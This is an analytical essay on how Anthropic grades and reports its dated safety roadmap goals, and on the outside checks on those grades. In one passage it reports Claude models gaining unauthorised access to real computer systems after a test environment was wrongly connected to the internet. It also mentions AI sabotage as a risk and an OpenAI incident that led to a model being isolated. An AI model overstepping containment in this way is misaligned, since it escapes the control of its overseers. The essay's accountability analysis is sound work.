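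Anthropic does best on the test of making changes public. The roadmap's change log appears above the current goals, so readers see what has changed first. The log includes successes, but also a postponed goal, a retired goal and an admission that some work was incomplete. This is close to the change history that Jones and Tatlow recommend for climate targets.

The gap concerns the list of security improvements, to which Anthropic added datacentre security and platform security in October. The archive doesn't include the earlier version of the goal. Adding work makes the goal broader, but it can also make a "strong majority" easier to reach. Suppose a company has completed 28 of 40 improvements, or 70%. If it adds ten more and completes them all, it reaches 38 of 50, or 76%, without further progress on the original list. Anthropic could avoid this doubt by publishing the share that counts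 as a strong majority and grading the original items separately.

The deadlines also need to fall before the AI capabilities they prepare for. Anthropic thinks AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have achieved most of its goals by then. Tying the goals to a capability is useful, but the broad security goal isn't due until July 2027. If AI reaches that threshold in early 2027, Anthropic could meet its security deadline and still be several months late. Anthropic also decides when AI has reached the threshold, and it has revised the definition twice since February.

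An outsider can check whether the goals cover the main sources of harm by comparing them with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. The report covers known and novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. The red-teaming goal addressed biological weapons, the records goal should help detect sabotage, and a policy goal now concerns the speed of AI development. Anthropic has no separate dated goal for novel weapons, though it has plans that apply once a model reaches a threshold.

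None of the goals' public summaries mentions keeping models contained during tests, though the list of security improvements may cover it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three containment failures, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own testing.

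On people and money, Anthropic's policy makes one officer responsible for carrying it out and for overseeing the allocation of sufficient resources, which is better than leaving responsibility unclear. But the roadmap doesn't show who leads each goal or how many people work on it. The prototype's delay suggests these details would help, because with them an outsider could have seen staff move to other work before the deadline changed.

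### Can Anthropic miss a goal under its own rules?

Anthropic's promise to "strive to avoid" weakening goals is hard to enforce because it covers only goals that the company changes simply because it can't meet them. Anthropic said it had chosen to do other work, both when the prototype was delayed and when the physical security was missing. That may well have been the safer choice. But companies rarely find a task completely impossible. They usually lack enough staff or time, and using those for other work is a choice of priorities. If the furniture maker spent its boiler money on a new roof, it could also say that its priorities had changed.

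A stronger rule would specify in advance which kinds of work can displace a safety goal and who can approve the change. Anthropic did state one condition in advance, that it might drop the prototype depending on what it learned in Phase 1, but this didn't cover delaying Phase 1 itself.

Anthropic says that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it, as Williams and Freund note, but it has attached no other penalty to the goals. Climate companies that admitted missing a target got more bad publicity than those that kept quiet, so the company that logs its progress most honestly may be embarrassed the most. Outsiders can reduce that problem by criticizing a company less for postponing a goal openly than for doing so silently.

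### Who checks the grades?

Three outside or partly outside checks come close to the roadmap, but none requires anyone to regrade its goals:

- About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It could confirm that Anthropic published an update, but it wouldn't have to judge whether "broadly achieved" was fair.
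- External reviewers may examine Anthropic's risk reports, which must discuss changes to the roadmap and any missed goals.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust sees the unredacted roadmap, can request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. The policy doesn't ask it to grade the goals.

A full external review of a risk report would come closest to an outside check on Anthropic's grades, because at least one reviewer must see each section. It could still overlook a generous grade, because the report has to cover goals that Anthropic failed to meet, and a goal it has marked "completed" may not appear as a problem.

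The policy's terms for reviewers are fairly strong. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers can publish their concerns as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Anthropic still selects the reviewers, but it needs the trust's approval.

A review by METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models, shows why independence is useful. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably disagree with the section's conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but still recommended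 better surveys and additional sources. METR reviewed only this one risk argument and didn't grade the roadmap.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the trust hadn't requested an external review of the August risk report. He also described the reported progress on several safeguards linked to the roadmap as marginal. The trust could ask for a review of the next report that also covers the October grades.

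Anthropic sometimes corrects its own assessments. In August it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February report had overlooked the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. The correction counts in Anthropic's favour, but the mistaken rating went uncorrected for months.

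Outsiders can do some checking when a promise is precise enough. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues from the policy's wording that Anthropic failed to publish a required analysis of its Mythos model on time. The argument depends partly on when a limited release becomes a public one, which Anthropic hadn't defined, and a vague term like this can leave even a promise with a deadline open to dispute.

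Employees are another possible check, because they can see the full roadmap and may know whether a team finished its work. Anthropic has a process for staff to report suspected breaches of the policy, including anonymously, and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. These protections make it riskier for the company to publish a plainly false grade, but they do less to deter a doubtful grade of "broadly achieved", since missing a non-binding goal may not breach the policy.

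Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators who will get deeper access than outside reviewers usually have. Anthropic could ask them to grade each roadmap goal before it publishes its own verdict. The evaluators could read the data-retention report and the full security list in confidence, then publish only the grade and any disagreement.

### Comparing Anthropic with other companies

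An outsider should be careful about ranking Anthropic against OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI on this record. Counting missed goals would favour companies that published few or none. A fair comparison would start with a list of each company's dated safety goals, compiled in the same way. If the outsider doesn't know whether a company has such goals, its entry should be "unknown", because a safety framework with no dates doesn't rule out dated goals published elsewhere.

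Actions that companies take without a dated goal should also count, but separately. According to a letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Casar, OpenAI responded to an incident involving an internal research model by isolating the model, holding back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, and publishing a full technical report on 26 August. The letter asked whether Anthropic would take comparable steps over its own incidents and complained that Anthropic had withheld information from members of Congress. Anthropic's detailed roadmap log doesn't make it the more open company on every subject.

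Outside assessors can also compare companies without relying on what each one chooses to promise. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information. METR examined the models' abilities and alignment, and how the companies monitored them. An assessor with similar access could ask every company for its dated safety goals, including internal ones, and grade them all by the same rules.
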